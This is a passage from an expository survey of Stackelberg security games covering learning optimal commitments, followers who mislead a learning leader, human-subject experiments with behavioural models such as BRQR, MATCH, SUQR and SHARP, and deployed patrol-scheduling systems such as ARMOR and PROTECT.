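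Letchford and colleagues extended this search to games with any number of actions. Commitments that draw the same response from the follower form a region with flat sides. The algorithm first tries random commitments until it has found a point in every region that isn't tiny. It then picks a commitment that could still belong to either of two regions, observes the response, and uses binary search along a line to find a point on an unmapped boundary. A few more searches near that point determine the whole boundary. Once the leader knows all the boundaries, it can solve the usual linear programs.

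The number of trials grows in proportion to

Fk log k + dk²L

where d and k are the numbers of leader and follower actions, L is the number of bits of precision, and 1/F is the share of all commitments that the smallest relevant region takes up. F causes the trouble, because random trials can take a very long time to hit a small region. Peng and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Optimal Strategies to Commit To*, found a faster method but also showed that in the worst case the number of trials must grow exponentially with the number of leader actions.

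Security games again have enough structure to avoid this. *Learning Optimal Commitment to Overcome Insecurity* (Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia, 2014) gave the first method that needs only polynomially many trials. The number of trials grew as n^6.5 for n targets. Peng and colleagues reduced this to n³, and *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) reduced it to roughly n. For eight gates, that means about 740,000, 512 and 8 trials, ignoring constants and the factor that depends on the required precision.

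Letchford and colleagues acknowledge that learning by experiment may be too risky in security, where each failed test could be a successful attack, and suggest that electronic commerce is a more suitable setting. By the same reasoning, a spam filter could run experiments that would be too dangerous at an airport.

### When the followers keep changing

Most deployed AI systems face a stream of different people. *Commitment Without Regrets* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2015) allows any sequence of attackers, as long as each comes from a known list of types. The leader can't expect to choose the best commitment for every attacker, so the paper compares the leader's performance with that of the best single commitment in hindsight.

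In the small game with types v = 1 and v = 2, the best commitment is always to play a with probability either just under 1/2 or just under 2/3. The leader assigns a weight to each of these two commitments and, in each round, picks one with probability proportional to its weight. After the round, the leader lowers the weight of whichever would have done worse. If more than a twelfth of the followers have v = 1, the weight gradually moves to the commitment just under 1/2. The leader doesn't need a prior, and the average regret shrinks to zero. This method, called Hedge, also works in larger games with a longer list of candidate commitments.

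Sometimes the leader sees a clue before each encounter. For example, a wildlife ranger has camera footage, and a company knows the domain in which it deploys a model, which affects which attacks are likely. If an adversary controls both the clues and the types, no method can keep regret from growing in proportion to the number of rounds. Balcan, Fragkia and Harris show what the leader can achieve if the clue determines the type through an unknown rule from a known family.

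The leader can predict the follower's type and play the best commitment against it. The standard measure of how hard such predictions are, the Littlestone dimension, is the number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best predictor. It counts all mistakes equally, although some reduce the leader's payoff more than others. A leader who mistakes a v = 2 follower for a v = 1 follower loses 0.17, and one who makes the opposite mistake loses 1.83. If the same commitment is best against two types, a leader who confuses them loses nothing. Balcan, Fragkia and Harris therefore define a new measure that combines the family of rules with the leader's payoffs, and prove that it determines the lowest regret the leader can achieve. In one of their games, an adversary can force endless mistakes about the type, yet the leader learns to play optimally.

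These results assume that the leader knows how every type of follower will respond. *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. It shows that if the leader sees only the followers' actions, its regret can grow exponentially with the number of bits needed to write down the followers' payoffs. For 32-bit payoffs, the regret can be on the order of 2⁶⁴. In the games used to prove this, the leader earns something only in one tiny region of commitments and gets identical feedback everywhere else, so it has to search blindly. If the leader learns each follower's type after the round, regret grows only as the square root of the number of rounds (for a fixed number of leader actions).

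Bollini and colleagues conclude that observing actions alone isn't enough for a useful guarantee, which seems too pessimistic for human followers. A commitment that works only inside a tiny region would fail against anyone who misjudged the probabilities slightly, so a sensible leader wouldn't want it. Letchford and colleagues ignore very small regions partly for this reason. The need to learn followers' types is a more serious obstacle. A bank that catches a fraudster may find out what he was after, but a chatbot's provider usually sees only the prompts.

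### Why mistakes reveal preferences

So far the follower has always played a best response, and the leader has learned from each response only which side of a boundary its commitment was on. People who make mistakes can reveal more. At the even mix, a perfect follower chooses d for every v between 1 and 2, so the leader learns nothing about v by repeating the commitment. A logit follower with λ = 5 chooses d 50 per cent of the time if v = 1, 78 per cent if v = 1.5, and 92 per cent if v = 2. From a hundred choices, the leader can typically estimate v to within about 0.1.

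*Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this. If the leader has m actions and can see the follower's exact choice probabilities, m suitably chosen commitments are enough to recover everything about the follower's payoffs that affects its behaviour, however many actions the follower has. If the leader sees only one choice at a time, the number of observations needed grows roughly as mn log(mn)/ε², where n is the number of follower actions and ε is the allowed error. There is no exponential worst case, because the follower has some chance of choosing every action, and how often it chooses an action shows how close that action is to the best.

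A leader that assumes a perfect follower may also choose an action that does very badly when the follower makes a mistake. In an example from Wu and colleagues, the follower gets 1 from a good action and 0.9 from a bad one, whatever the leader does. A perfect follower always chooses the good action, so the leader picks the row that gives it 1.1 over the row that gives it 0.9. But if the follower chooses the bad action, the leader gets −99 from the first row and would have got 100 from the second. With λ = 7.6, a value that Wu and colleagues take from experiments with people, the follower would choose the bad action about a third of the time, and the leader would average about −31 with the first row.

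The method relies on a behavioural model. Suppose that v is 1.5 and λ is 5, but the leader believes λ is 2.5. It sees the follower choose d 78 per cent of the time at the even mix and concludes that v is 2. Even unlimited data from this one commitment would not reveal the mistake, but a second commitment would. At p = 0.6, the leader would expect d 62 per cent of the time but see it only half the time.

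*Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality* (Chen, Lei and colleagues, 2025) selects each commitment by how much the response is likely to reveal about what the follower wants. In the small game, the most informative commitments leave the follower close to indifferent. Under those commitments it often chooses c, and the leader loses two points. Chen and colleagues therefore add a version that weighs what the leader learns against the points it loses.

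The leader can do without any model of the follower. In *Solving Strongly Convex and Smooth Stackelberg Games Without Modeling the Follower* (Li and Han, 2023), the leader makes small changes to its action, observes roughly optimal responses, and moves in the direction that lowers its cost. It ends up near the best action, at a distance that depends on how inexact the responses are. This requires the follower's best response to change gradually as the leader's action changes. The assumption holds for a driver who slows down a little when a robot car edges forward, but not for a follower who jumps from c to d.

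### People may mislead the learner

The main objection to learning from people's choices is that people can choose so as to influence what the learner infers. Suppose v is really 2. If the follower responds honestly, the leader ends up playing a with probability close to 2/3, and the follower gets 0.67 a round. If the follower behaves as though v were 1, the leader settles on the even mix and the follower gets 1.

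To keep up the pretence during the leader's six tests, the follower must choose c when it would prefer d. This lowers its payoff by 1.16 in total, but it then gains 0.33 in every later round, so its gains exceed the loss by the fourth round after the tests. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) studies this kind of deception, in which a follower consistently imitates another type. The leader can't detect it from the responses, because an honest follower of the other type would give the same ones.

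A follower can also fake payoffs that no real type has. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) shows that the follower can always compute fake payoffs that are optimal or nearly optimal for it. If the leader in the small game knows only that v is positive, the follower should act as though v were barely above zero. The leader then has to play b almost all the time to get the follower to play d, and the follower earns nearly 2, the most it can get in this game.

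A leader who keeps adapting lets a patient opponent take over the leader's role. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) proves this for players who move at the same time. If one player sticks to a fixed mixed strategy, any no-regret learner on the other side eventually plays a best response to it, so the player with the fixed strategy gets the payoff of a Stackelberg leader. If developers automatically retrain an AI system on its users' behaviour, users could exploit it in the same way.

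Most work on learning avoids the problem by assumption. Letchford and colleagues suppose that a new follower arrives each round or that the follower is myopic, caring only about the current round. *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (2025) makes the same assumption and defends it for online platforms and security games. The assumption is plausible for a large platform, where one customer's choices barely affect future prices, but less so for a criminal group that finds a gap in a fraud detector and uses it sparingly so that the bank won't notice.

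Haghtalab and colleagues allow for followers who think ahead, but assume that they value a payoff one round later at only γ times its present value, with γ below 1. Their remedy is to learn slowly. If the leader doesn't act on a response until D rounds later, and payoffs lie between 0 and 1, a lie today can gain the follower at most

γᴰ + γᴰ⁺¹ + … = γᴰ/(1 − γ).

The follower will therefore never give up more than this amount in the current round, which makes it a near-best responder, so the leader needs a learning method that works with near-best responses. In the small game, a follower that lies on the first test loses 0.25 and later gains at most 0.33 per round. A delay of 25 rounds makes that lie unprofitable when γ = 0.9, but the leader has to wait 487 rounds when γ = 0.99.

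A delay of any length still leaves room for small lies near the threshold. At p = 0.66, a follower with v = 2 loses only 0.02 by choosing c, so the leader has to treat responses near the threshold as unreliable and stop a little short of it. Haghtalab and colleagues' method for security games does this, and its regret still grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, plus a term that depends on 1/(1 − γ).

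Slow learning relies on people being impatient or expecting to leave the game soon. How impatient they need to be depends more on real time than on the number of rounds. An attacker who would accept 10 per cent less to be paid a year earlier has an effective horizon of over nine years, whether he attacks hourly or monthly. A company cannot wait that long to fix a fraud detector, and every day of delay leaves a known weakness open to other attackers. Slow learning suits systems whose attackers expect to move on within weeks.

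Güçlü, Bose and Başar (2026), in *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design*, limit the total amount of manipulation instead. In their game, both players choose numbers and have quadratic costs, and the leader sees the follower's actions with some random noise. The follower can depart from its honest response, but the sum of the squared departures over T rounds, suitably scaled, can't exceed a budget C. They prove that the lowest regret any learning rule can guarantee is of the order of

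max{log T, min{C, T}}.

A follower with a small, fixed budget therefore does little lasting damage, while one whose budget grows in proportion to T can keep the leader's average loss from shrinking. The proof supposes that a rule can learn two similar types accurately. A follower of one type could then imitate the other by shifting all its actions by a constant. The leader would see exactly the same data in both cases, so even more sophisticated statistics couldn't tell the two types apart.

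Manipulation doesn't always hurt the leader. Güçlü and colleagues give an example in which the learning rule is already biased, and a moderate amount of manipulation pushes the estimate towards the truth. But a designer who knew about the bias would remove it, so the example gives little reason to tolerate manipulation.

A known range of payoffs limits the damage from deception even if the follower is endlessly patient. If the leader is sure that v is at least 1, no lie can push it below the even mix, and its payoff is at least about 3.5 once it stops testing. Deception then lowers its payoff by at most 0.17 a round, the same amount it would lose by planning against the worst payoff from the start. The designer needs a reason to trust the range, though. If the range comes from how people behaved towards an earlier version of the system, those people may have had an interest in misleading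 that version too.

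## How did the strategies do against people in experiments?

Each of these methods makes a different assumption about how people respond to a commitment. Starting in 2010, researchers mainly at the University of Southern California tested these assumptions on human subjects. Most of their experiments used the game described earlier, in which three guards protect eight doors (or gates) and a player picks one to open. The player knows both sides' payoffs at every door and, in most of the experiments, the probability that a guard is there.

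The researchers scored each commitment by the defender's expected payoff at the door each person picked, averaged over all the players. Using expected payoffs kept the random draw of the defender's action from affecting the comparison. Because the scores measured average performance against the people who took part, they could show how much a defender gives up to get maximin's guarantee, but they couldn't refute the guarantee itself.

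### Students at eight doors

In 2010, Pita and colleagues reported 2,960 games with 218 engineering students. Each student started with $8 and gained or lost 15 cents per point. The games used four payoff tables and four levels of observation: nothing, five past guard placements, twenty past placements, or the exact probabilities. Forty students faced each combination. The commitments were the SSE, maximin, a uniformly random placement, and three versions of COBRA, which plans for the worst of the attacker's nearly best responses.

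In the first game, where players saw the exact probabilities on the screen, one version of COBRA earned the defender −0.33 on average, while the SSE earned −2.19. Yang and colleagues later reprinted the game's payoffs, so we can work out what each door was worth to the player.

| Door | SSE: chance of a guard | Player expects | Defender expects | COBRA: chance of a guard | Player expects | Defender expects |
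|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.0 | −5.00 | 0 | 1.0 | −5.00 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 1.4 | −0.97 | 0.64 | 0.7 | −0.30 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 1.4 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 3.1 | −0.30 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 1.4 | −1.38 | 0.63 | 0.3 | −0.30 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 0.06 | 0.52 | 1.8 | −0.30 |
| 6 | 0 | 1.0 | −1.00 | 0 | 1.0 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.62 | 1.4 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 2.2 | −0.30 |
| 8 | 0.27 | 1.4 | −4.57 | 0.41 | 0.5 | −3.32 |

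The SSE makes six doors equally good for the player, and the defender counts on the player choosing door 7. Only five of the forty students chose it. The defender averaged −2.19, so at least twelve students must have chosen door 1 or door 8, where the defender loses most. If the students had picked doors at random, the defender would have averaged a smaller loss, −1.51. The students seem to have preferred doors that probably had no guard.

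COBRA's commitment makes door 3 by far the best choice for the player, and the defender loses only one point if door 3 is unguarded. Thirty-eight of the forty students picked one of the five doors where the defender's expected score is −0.30. The average implies that the other two picked door 6, so nobody picked door 1 or door 8, although COBRA protects them little better than the SSE does. Maximin would have held the expected loss to 1.63 at every door. COBRA did better than that on average, but someone who only wanted to hurt the defender could have made it lose five points.

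This version of COBRA assumed that the students leaned towards treating all doors as equally well guarded, which should have been wrong because they could read the true probabilities. Yet COBRA did worse without this assumption. Pita and colleagues suggest that people struggle to compare doors whose probabilities are all similar, and that the assumption helped by making the commitment more uneven. This explanation is plausible, but they came up with it after seeing the results.

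In the third game, the SSE earned −1.50 when students saw the exact probabilities, significantly better than every other commitment. Departures from the predicted response hurt the defender less in this game, with a worst case of −3.16, than in the first two, with worst cases of −4.56 and −4.21. Pita and colleagues then tried a new anchoring value on another forty students and got −1.35, but this is weaker evidence because they chose the value after a failure rather than in advance.

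The choice of games also favoured COBRA. Pita and colleagues designed three of the four so that small departures from the SSE response would hurt the defender, because COBRA protects against that. The fourth was zero-sum, so the SSE, maximin and COBRA without anchoring all gave the same commitment. Even in that game, COBRA with anchoring did significantly better against students who had seen only five placements.

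Anchoring mattered most when students had not observed the guards at all. They then chose doors roughly as if a guard were equally likely to be at any of them. In one game, a defender who expected this would have earned 0.70 instead of −1.46, but only by putting nearly all the guards on the few doors with the most attractive payoffs. An attacker who watched for a day would see this and choose a different door.

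### Quantal response beats COBRA

COBRA treats every response within its margin as possible and rules out the rest. In 2011, Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues proposed an alternative called BRQR ("best response to quantal response") in *Improving Resource Allocation Strategy against Human Adversaries in Security Games*. BRQR fits λ to people's past choices and picks the commitment with the highest expected payoff against a logit attacker with that λ. The calculation can stop at a local optimum, so the program starts from many random points and keeps the best result.

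Their larger 2013 study used workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Between 80 and 91 people played each game, for 50 cents plus one cent per point. Yang and colleagues tested BRQR with λ = 0.76, fitted to the students' choices, and with λ = 0.55, fitted to earlier choices by online workers. Both versions did significantly better than maximin in all seven payoff tables, than the SSE in six, and than COBRA in five (one of these only at the 10 per cent level). Neither had a significant advantage over COBRA in the other two, which included the game in the table above.

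COBRA often lost points at gates just outside its margin. In the second payoff table, it left gate 6 unguarded because the attacker could gain only one point there, against an average of about 3.2 at gate 2. But the one point was certain, and about a tenth of the players took it, in which case the defender lost six points. BRQR avoids this because it assumes a logit attacker, who has some chance of choosing every gate.

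Yang and colleagues also tested commitments based on prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people weigh risks. The theory usually assumes that people overweight small probabilities and feel losses more keenly than gains. These commitments generally did worse than BRQR. Fewer than 30 per cent of players chose the gate that prospect theory predicted, and about a third chose the gate with the highest expected payoff. Neither prospect theory nor payoff maximization allows for the majority of players who chose a gate other than the one it predicted. Quantal response gives each gate a probability and came much closer to the overall pattern of choices.

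As intended, maximin's results varied least from player to player, and its worst result was usually better than any other commitment's. BRQR had the next-best worst results, ahead of COBRA, while the SSE's were among the lowest. So in these games, modelling people with BRQR improved the defender's average and still gave a better worst result than COBRA's explicit margin. However, that worst result covers only gates that someone chose, so it gives no protection against a new kind of attacker.

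### A bad fit can be worse than a rough guess

BRQR's results depend on λ, and fitting it to more relevant data doesn't always help. *Toward Addressing Human Behavior with Observational Uncertainty in Security Games* (Pita, Yang and colleagues, 2011) repeated the comparison with players who saw only five past placements of the guards. The researchers first ran the games with 33 people, using λ = 0.76, and then refitted λ to the players' choices. This gave an estimate of 0.12, which describes people who choose almost at random.

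Against people who seem to choose at random, a defender has little reason to protect gates merely because they attract attackers. In one game, the refitted commitment cut the chance of a guard at gate 4 from 44 to 15 per cent. If the gate was attacked while unguarded, the attacker gained nine points and the defender lost only three. Half of the eighteen players chose gate 4, which was their best option. The players in the first experiment had looked random partly because they had seen so little, but they could still recognise a very good opportunity.

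Adding anchoring to BRQR raised its average in all four games. None of the differences in either experiment was statistically significant, so the study doesn't settle whether BRQR or COBRA is better against people who have seen little. The failure at gate 4 is more informative than the averages because it shows the danger of relying on a low λ without knowing why people chose badly.

### MATCH beats quantal response

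In 2012, Pita and colleagues compared BRQR with MATCH, which limits the defender's loss in proportion to the attacker's mistake. They ran 8,823 games with 363 online workers, whom they paid $1.50 plus 15 cents per point in a random sample of their games. The study covered 104 payoff tables, while earlier studies had covered at most ten. The researchers chose 100 new tables from a thousand generated games so that the two methods' commitments ranged from nearly identical to very different.

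| | MATCH significantly better | No significant difference | BRQR significantly better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four older games | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 100 new games | 42 | 52 | 6 |

MATCH therefore did as well as BRQR or better in 98 of 104 games (94 per cent). Over half of those 98 were draws, and with only 25 to 42 players per game, the tests could have missed a real difference. But MATCH's 44 wins to BRQR's six are still a clear result. If the methods had been equally good, about five of the 104 tests would have been significant by chance, split between the two methods.

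To test whether BRQR had lost because it used a single λ of about 0.75 for every game, Pita and colleagues took fifteen of the games that MATCH had won and refitted λ for each, using the choices people had made in that game. The estimates ranged from 0.01 to 1.39. With 41 new players, MATCH still did significantly better in eight games and BRQR in none. Using only games that MATCH had already won favoured MATCH, but BRQR had the advantage of data from each game it played.

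The logit formula itself was part of the problem. A standard test of fit rejected its predictions in 83 of the 100 new games, and in all fifteen games after the refitting. Changing λ makes the predicted attacker more or less careful about expected payoff, but no value of λ can describe an attacker who responds to something else. MATCH had no parameters fitted to data (β was 1 throughout) and didn't predict which mistakes people would make.

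### Modelling what people look at

Nguyen and colleagues reversed the result a year later by changing what the model assumes people care about. Their model, subjective utility quantal response (SUQR), replaces expected payoff with a weighted sum of the three numbers the attacker sees for each target:

Û(i) = w₁xᵢ + w₂Rᵃ(i) + w₃Pᵃ(i)

As before, xᵢ is the chance that target i is guarded, and Rᵃ(i) and Pᵃ(i) are the attacker's reward and penalty there. Û(i) replaces λUᵃ(i) in the logit formula.

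The researchers fitted the weights to the choices of 33 online workers in ten games and got −9.85, 0.37 and 0.15. With these weights, a ten-percentage-point increase in the chance that a target is guarded cuts the odds of someone picking it over any other target by about 63 per cent. The target's reward would have to rise by 2.7 points to offset this.

SUQR's sum is an odd way to evaluate a gamble, because a harsh penalty puts people off even at a gate that never has a guard. An expected payoff weights the penalty by the chance of incurring it, so the penalty shouldn't matter there at all. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that people use simple rules instead of multiplying. SUQR's predictions passed the test of fit in 51 of the 100 games from the MATCH study, while quantal response's passed in only eight. Pita and colleagues had counted 17 for quantal response, using a very slightly different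 λ.

The students' first game gives a rough independent check. Against the SSE commitment, quantal response with λ = 0.76 predicts that the defender will earn −1.41, and SUQR with the online workers' weights predicts −2.85. The defender actually earned −2.19 against the students, about halfway between the two predictions. SUQR correctly predicts that more people will choose the unguarded doors, but it overestimates how many.

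The defender's best commitment against a SUQR attacker is called SU-BRQR. Nguyen and colleagues tested it with 547 subjects in 11,102 games, using 22 payoff tables in which the competing methods gave clearly different commitments. They also improved MATCH by measuring the attacker's mistakes with SUQR's weighted sum instead of expected payoff, and by using SUQR to choose β.

| SU-BRQR compared with | Players | Wins | Draws | Losses |
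|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATCH with β = 1 | Online workers | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| MATCH with the weighted sum | Online workers | 8 | 12 | 2 |
| MATCH with a chosen β | Online workers | 8 | 12 | 2 |
| MATCH with both changes | Online workers | 5 | 14 | 3 |
| MATCH with β = 1 | Intelligence experts | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| MATCH with β = 1, 24 targets, old weights | Online workers | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| MATCH with β = 1, 24 targets, new weights | Online workers | 11 | 10 | 1 |

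Against untuned MATCH, the model clearly won. Against MATCH with both changes, five wins to three is too close to show that either is better. The improved MATCH isn't a purely worst-case method, since its description of the attacker comes from the same data. Knowing that people avoid guards more strongly than expected payoff would suggest seems to have mattered most, and a defender who knew that could do well with either method. Nguyen and colleagues still preferred SU-BRQR, partly because choosing β means solving the MATCH problem for up to a hundred values.

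In the tests with 24 targets and nine guards, SU-BRQR did better when its weights were fitted to data from games of that size. With weights from the eight-gate games, it won eight times and lost three. After the researchers refitted the weights to 388 choices from the larger games, it won eleven times and lost once. So a few hundred choices were enough to make a model better than a robust method with no data, as long as the form of the model was roughly right.

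### When players come back

In the experiments so far, each commitment was fixed in advance and the players' results couldn't affect later rounds. In *A Game of Thrones* (2015), Kar, Fang and colleagues studied players who returned for five rounds over about two weeks. Each player played a poacher who placed a snare in one of 25 squares of a wildlife park, and nine rangers protected nine of the squares. The squares differed in how many animals they held and how far the poacher had to travel to reach them. Between 42 and 49 online workers started each version of the game, and an average of 38 finished. They earned $7.60 on average, including a bonus for completing all five rounds.

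The defender started with maximin because it had no data. After each round, the researchers fitted a behavioural model to the choices so far and used it to compute the next commitment. A separate group of people faced each model.

The first fits of SUQR produced a positive w₁, which implies that poachers like squares with more rangers. Kar and colleagues proved that the defender's best commitment against such poachers doesn't randomise, so it leaves some squares permanently unprotected. To fix the sign, they replaced the true chance of a ranger, p, with a weighted version:

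f(p) = δpᵞ / (δpᵞ + (1 − p)ᵞ)

In the fitted curves, people underweighted low and medium probabilities and overweighted high ones, the opposite of what prospect theory predicts. In one example, with δ = 2.2 and γ = 2.4, a 25 per cent chance counts as only 14 per cent.

Even with this correction, all of the existing fitted models (SUQR and two variants) earned the defender significantly less than maximin in the second round. On one map, SUQR earned −5.26, while maximin earned −0.18. On another, SUQR did better than maximin from the third round on, but it took until the fifth to make up its earlier losses. The two variants hadn't caught up on either map after five rounds. One of them was the basis of the first version of PAWS, a tool for planning ranger patrols.

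Kar and colleagues argue that the defender's data lacked variety rather than volume. People in the first round had seen only one commitment, with a narrow range of probabilities. Maximin also tends to send more rangers where there are more animals, so the choices from that round can't easily separate attraction to animals from avoidance of rangers. Nguyen and colleagues had fitted SUQR to about 330 choices from ten different games, while Kar and colleagues had fewer than fifty, all from one commitment. A designer with data as limited as Kar and colleagues' data should probably stay close to maximin until people have responded to several different commitments.

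The poachers also learned from experience. Of those whose snare had succeeded, 75 per cent chose a similar square in the next round, compared with 52 per cent of those who had failed. Kar and colleagues built this into a model called SHARP. For each type of square, defined by its protection, animals, penalty and distance, it calculates

V = (successes − failures) / (successes + failures)

in every round and averages the results to get an attractiveness A between −1 and 1. If nobody has tried a type of square, SHARP estimates V from the five most similar types that people have tried.

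SHARP then adjusts the weighted sum by multiplying the terms for animals and penalty by 1 + dA, and those for rangers and distance by 1 − dA. In the researchers' example, a square with two animals and a 25 per cent chance of a ranger has a score of about −0.3. If everyone who tried it in the first round succeeded, the score rises to about 0.8, which roughly triples the odds that a poacher picks it. The factor d rises from 1/4 after the first round to 1 after the fourth, so the model relies less on past results while the defender has seen few kinds of response.

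SHARP was the only fitted model that avoided the second-round loss. On the map where SUQR earned −5.26, SHARP earned −0.10, slightly better than maximin. It did significantly better than the other fitted models in every round. Its caution about early data also helped, since a version with d fixed at 1 did worse than full SHARP, though still better than SUQR.

These players reacted to the results of their own attacks but had little reason to mislead the defender, since each was one of about forty and the game ended after five rounds. After a failed attack, SHARP predicts that people will avoid similar targets. A patient criminal group that knew this could deliberately fail in an attack on a target it planned to attack again later.

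### Students, online workers and real attackers

Nguyen and colleagues' security experts are the closest these studies come to professional attackers. All 27 had served or were serving in an elite Israeli intelligence unit. SU-BRQR, with weights fitted to online workers, earned more than the SSE in all 22 games, significantly so in 19. It averaged more than MATCH in only half of the games, so the model lost much of its advantage when the population changed.

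The experts played slightly better than the online workers, but they still weren't the perfect followers that the SSE assumes. Fitting ordinary quantal response to both groups gave λ = 0.91 for the experts and 0.77 for the workers. At these values, an expert would choose the better of two options that differ by one point 71 per cent of the time, and a worker 68 per cent. The experts' SUQR weights were −11.0, 0.54 and 0.35, which means they would accept ten percentage points more risk for about two extra points of reward, while the workers wanted 2.7 points.

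The dislike of guarded targets also appeared in other settings. In *Human Adversaries in Opportunistic Crime Security Games*, Dehghani Abbasi, Short and colleagues had online workers travel between six metro stations collecting stars while two officers patrolled. Players who met an officer lost time but no points. Of the ten models compared, the SUQR models predicted the players' moves significantly better than quantal response did, and the fitted probability curves again contradicted prospect theory. A longer sequel to *A Game of Thrones*, *Comparing human behavior models in repeated Stackelberg security games* (2016), reports that SHARP also did better than competing models against wildlife security experts at a national park in Indonesia, who know poachers well but aren't poachers themselves.

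A model that describes a group can still be wrong about most of its members. Cui and John (2014), in *Empirical Comparisons of Descriptive Multi-objective Adversary Models in Stackelberg Security Games*, reanalysed three of the eight-gate experiments, with 1,049 players. Expected payoff fitted worst of nine models in all three. But when they fitted the models to each player separately, no model was the best for a majority of players in any experiment. The most successful, a version of SUQR that also includes the defender's payoffs, was best for 282 of the 653 players in the largest experiment. Group averages are therefore useful to a defender facing thousands of small attacks, but of little use to one who fears a single serious attack and needs to predict an individual.

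Cui and John had expected some players to give up part of their own reward to hurt the defender. In two of the three experiments, the defender's payoffs affected people's choices about as much as their own payoffs did, but that doesn't show they were spiteful. When Nguyen and colleagues added the defender's payoffs to SUQR, both weights were positive, so players leaned slightly towards targets that were better for the defender. Maximin is designed for a saboteur, and there is no sign in the fitted weights that sabotage was common among people playing for a few dollars.

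The design of the games also limits how far the results apply to real attackers. Players in the eight-gate games had to attack something, whereas a real attacker can choose not to. In the MATCH and SUQR studies, the researchers excluded anyone who failed to choose an obviously best gate in a test game, which removed some of the most careless players. Players also didn't have to find the targets or discover what they were worth. *Evaluating Models of Human Behavior*, which is motivated by securing autonomous systems against cyber attackers, uses an adversarial multi-armed bandit, a game in which players learn which options give better rewards by trying them. That is closer to the position of someone probing a chatbot, who isn't given a list of options with the odds for each.

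Yang and colleagues acknowledge that neither their players nor the way the choices were presented matches a real security problem. They argue that the methods should still carry over because they rest on well-established features of human decision-making, and that a security agency can start with the laboratory parameters and adjust them over time. The evidence supports the claim about human decision-making better than the claim about starting parameters. People in every group departed from the best response and avoided likely guards, but the size of these effects changed with the players and the game. In the poaching experiments, adjusting over time meant losses in the second round. An agency that starts from laboratory weights should check how much its commitment would lose if someone attacked the targets that the model predicts nobody will attack.

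## What happened when security agencies used them?

Los Angeles airport police began scheduling patrols with a Stackelberg program in 2007, three years before Pita and colleagues published their experiments with students. Other agencies later used programs that made different assumptions about the attacker.

| System | User and first use | Assumed attacker | Source of the payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
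| ARMOR | Los Angeles airport police, 2007 | One of several types, each playing a best response | Police experts |
| IRIS | US Federal Air Marshal Service, 2009 | Plays a best response | Risk scores for features of flights |
| PROTECT | US Coast Guard in Boston, 2011 | Quantal response | Risk analysts; zero-sum |
| TRUSTS | Los Angeles Sheriff's Department, trials from 2012 | Riders who buy a ticket only if it costs less than the expected fine | Fares and fines; zero-sum |
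| PAWS | Wildlife rangers in Uganda, first test in 2014 | A behavioural model fitted to data | Wildlife and patrol data |

Only TRUSTS has a worst-case guarantee, because it models a zero-sum game, where the SSE commitment is also the maximin strategy. ARMOR and IRIS use SSE commitments in general-sum games. Korzhyk and colleagues defend using such commitments even when the attacker hasn't watched the patrols, but their argument doesn't fully cover ARMOR, because it assumes a single attacker with known payoffs and ARMOR allows for several attacker types.

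### How ARMOR schedules a checkpoint

The LAX police can't put a checkpoint on every road into the airport, so they need to vary which roads they check. *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police* (Jain, Tsai and colleagues, 2010) describes how the ARMOR software does this.

Police experts estimate how likely a checkpoint on each road is to catch an attacker and how much damage he could do by that route. They repeat this for each type of attacker and estimate how likely each type is. For example, they might give a well-financed group a probability of 20 per cent and an amateur 80 per cent. ARMOR uses these estimates to calculate the payoffs to the police and to the attacker, with and without a checkpoint, for each road and attacker type. Stored formulas adjust the payoffs for conditions such as passenger numbers, so officers don't have to enter them again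 every day.

ARMOR then builds a separate game for each time slot and computes the SSE, which gives the probability of a checkpoint on each road. It draws one schedule at random from those probabilities and displays it as a spreadsheet. Officers can require or forbid a checkpoint in any slot, or ask for another draw.

These options could undermine the commitment. If an officer redraws whenever a schedule looks odd, the probabilities change and the police no longer follow the strategy that ARMOR computed. Jain and colleagues report that officers rarely redrew schedules and chose not to modify them.

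IRIS has the same structure but far more targets. In one test, a week of flights in a single region would have required 10,284 payoffs. The researchers instead asked for 114 values describing features of flights and calculated the payoffs from those. This makes the task manageable, but one misjudged value can distort the payoffs of many flights.

### Detections at Los Angeles airport

Before ARMOR, the police rotated their checkpoints with some random changes and never used the same road two days in a row. An attacker who noticed this could drive in on the road used the day before, certain that it had no checkpoint. ARMOR removed this pattern, which anyone can confirm from the schedules without knowing anything about attackers.

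The evidence from detections is weaker. Checkpoints found 4 drug offences in the fifteen months before ARMOR and 30 in 2008, almost ten times as many per month. But the number of checkpoints also changed, as Jain and colleagues acknowledge, and the drivers weren't the attackers in the model. In January 2009, the police recorded seven finds, all of firearms, and three led to no arrest. These figures suggest that the checkpoints worked as searches, but they don't show how a terrorist would respond to the checkpoint probabilities. They therefore test neither the prediction of a best response nor any worst-case guarantee.

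Jain and colleagues also ran simulations with the airport's own payoffs for dog patrols. Three dog teams on computed schedules gave the police an average payoff of 1.11, while six teams assigned uniformly at random gave them −1.47. However, the simulated attacker always played a best response and broke ties in the defender's favour, as the computed schedules assume. The air marshals evaluated IRIS themselves and concluded that it met their requirements, but wouldn't disclose the details.

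### Patrol boats in Boston

PROTECT was the first of these systems to allow for an attacker who makes mistakes. In *A Deployed Quantal Response-Based Patrol Planning System for the U.S. Coast Guard*, An, Ordóñez and colleagues (2013) had no attack data from which to estimate λ, which measures how reliably the attacker chooses the best target. With Boston's payoffs, an attacker with λ = 0.5 chose almost at random, and one with λ = 4 nearly always chose the best target. The researchers treated every value in between as equally likely and found that planning for λ = 1.5 gave the highest average payoff.

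PROTECT's designers also made the game zero-sum so that they would not have to estimate the attacker's payoffs separately. PROTECT gives up some of the protection that minimax would have offered in such a game in order to do better against attackers who make mistakes.

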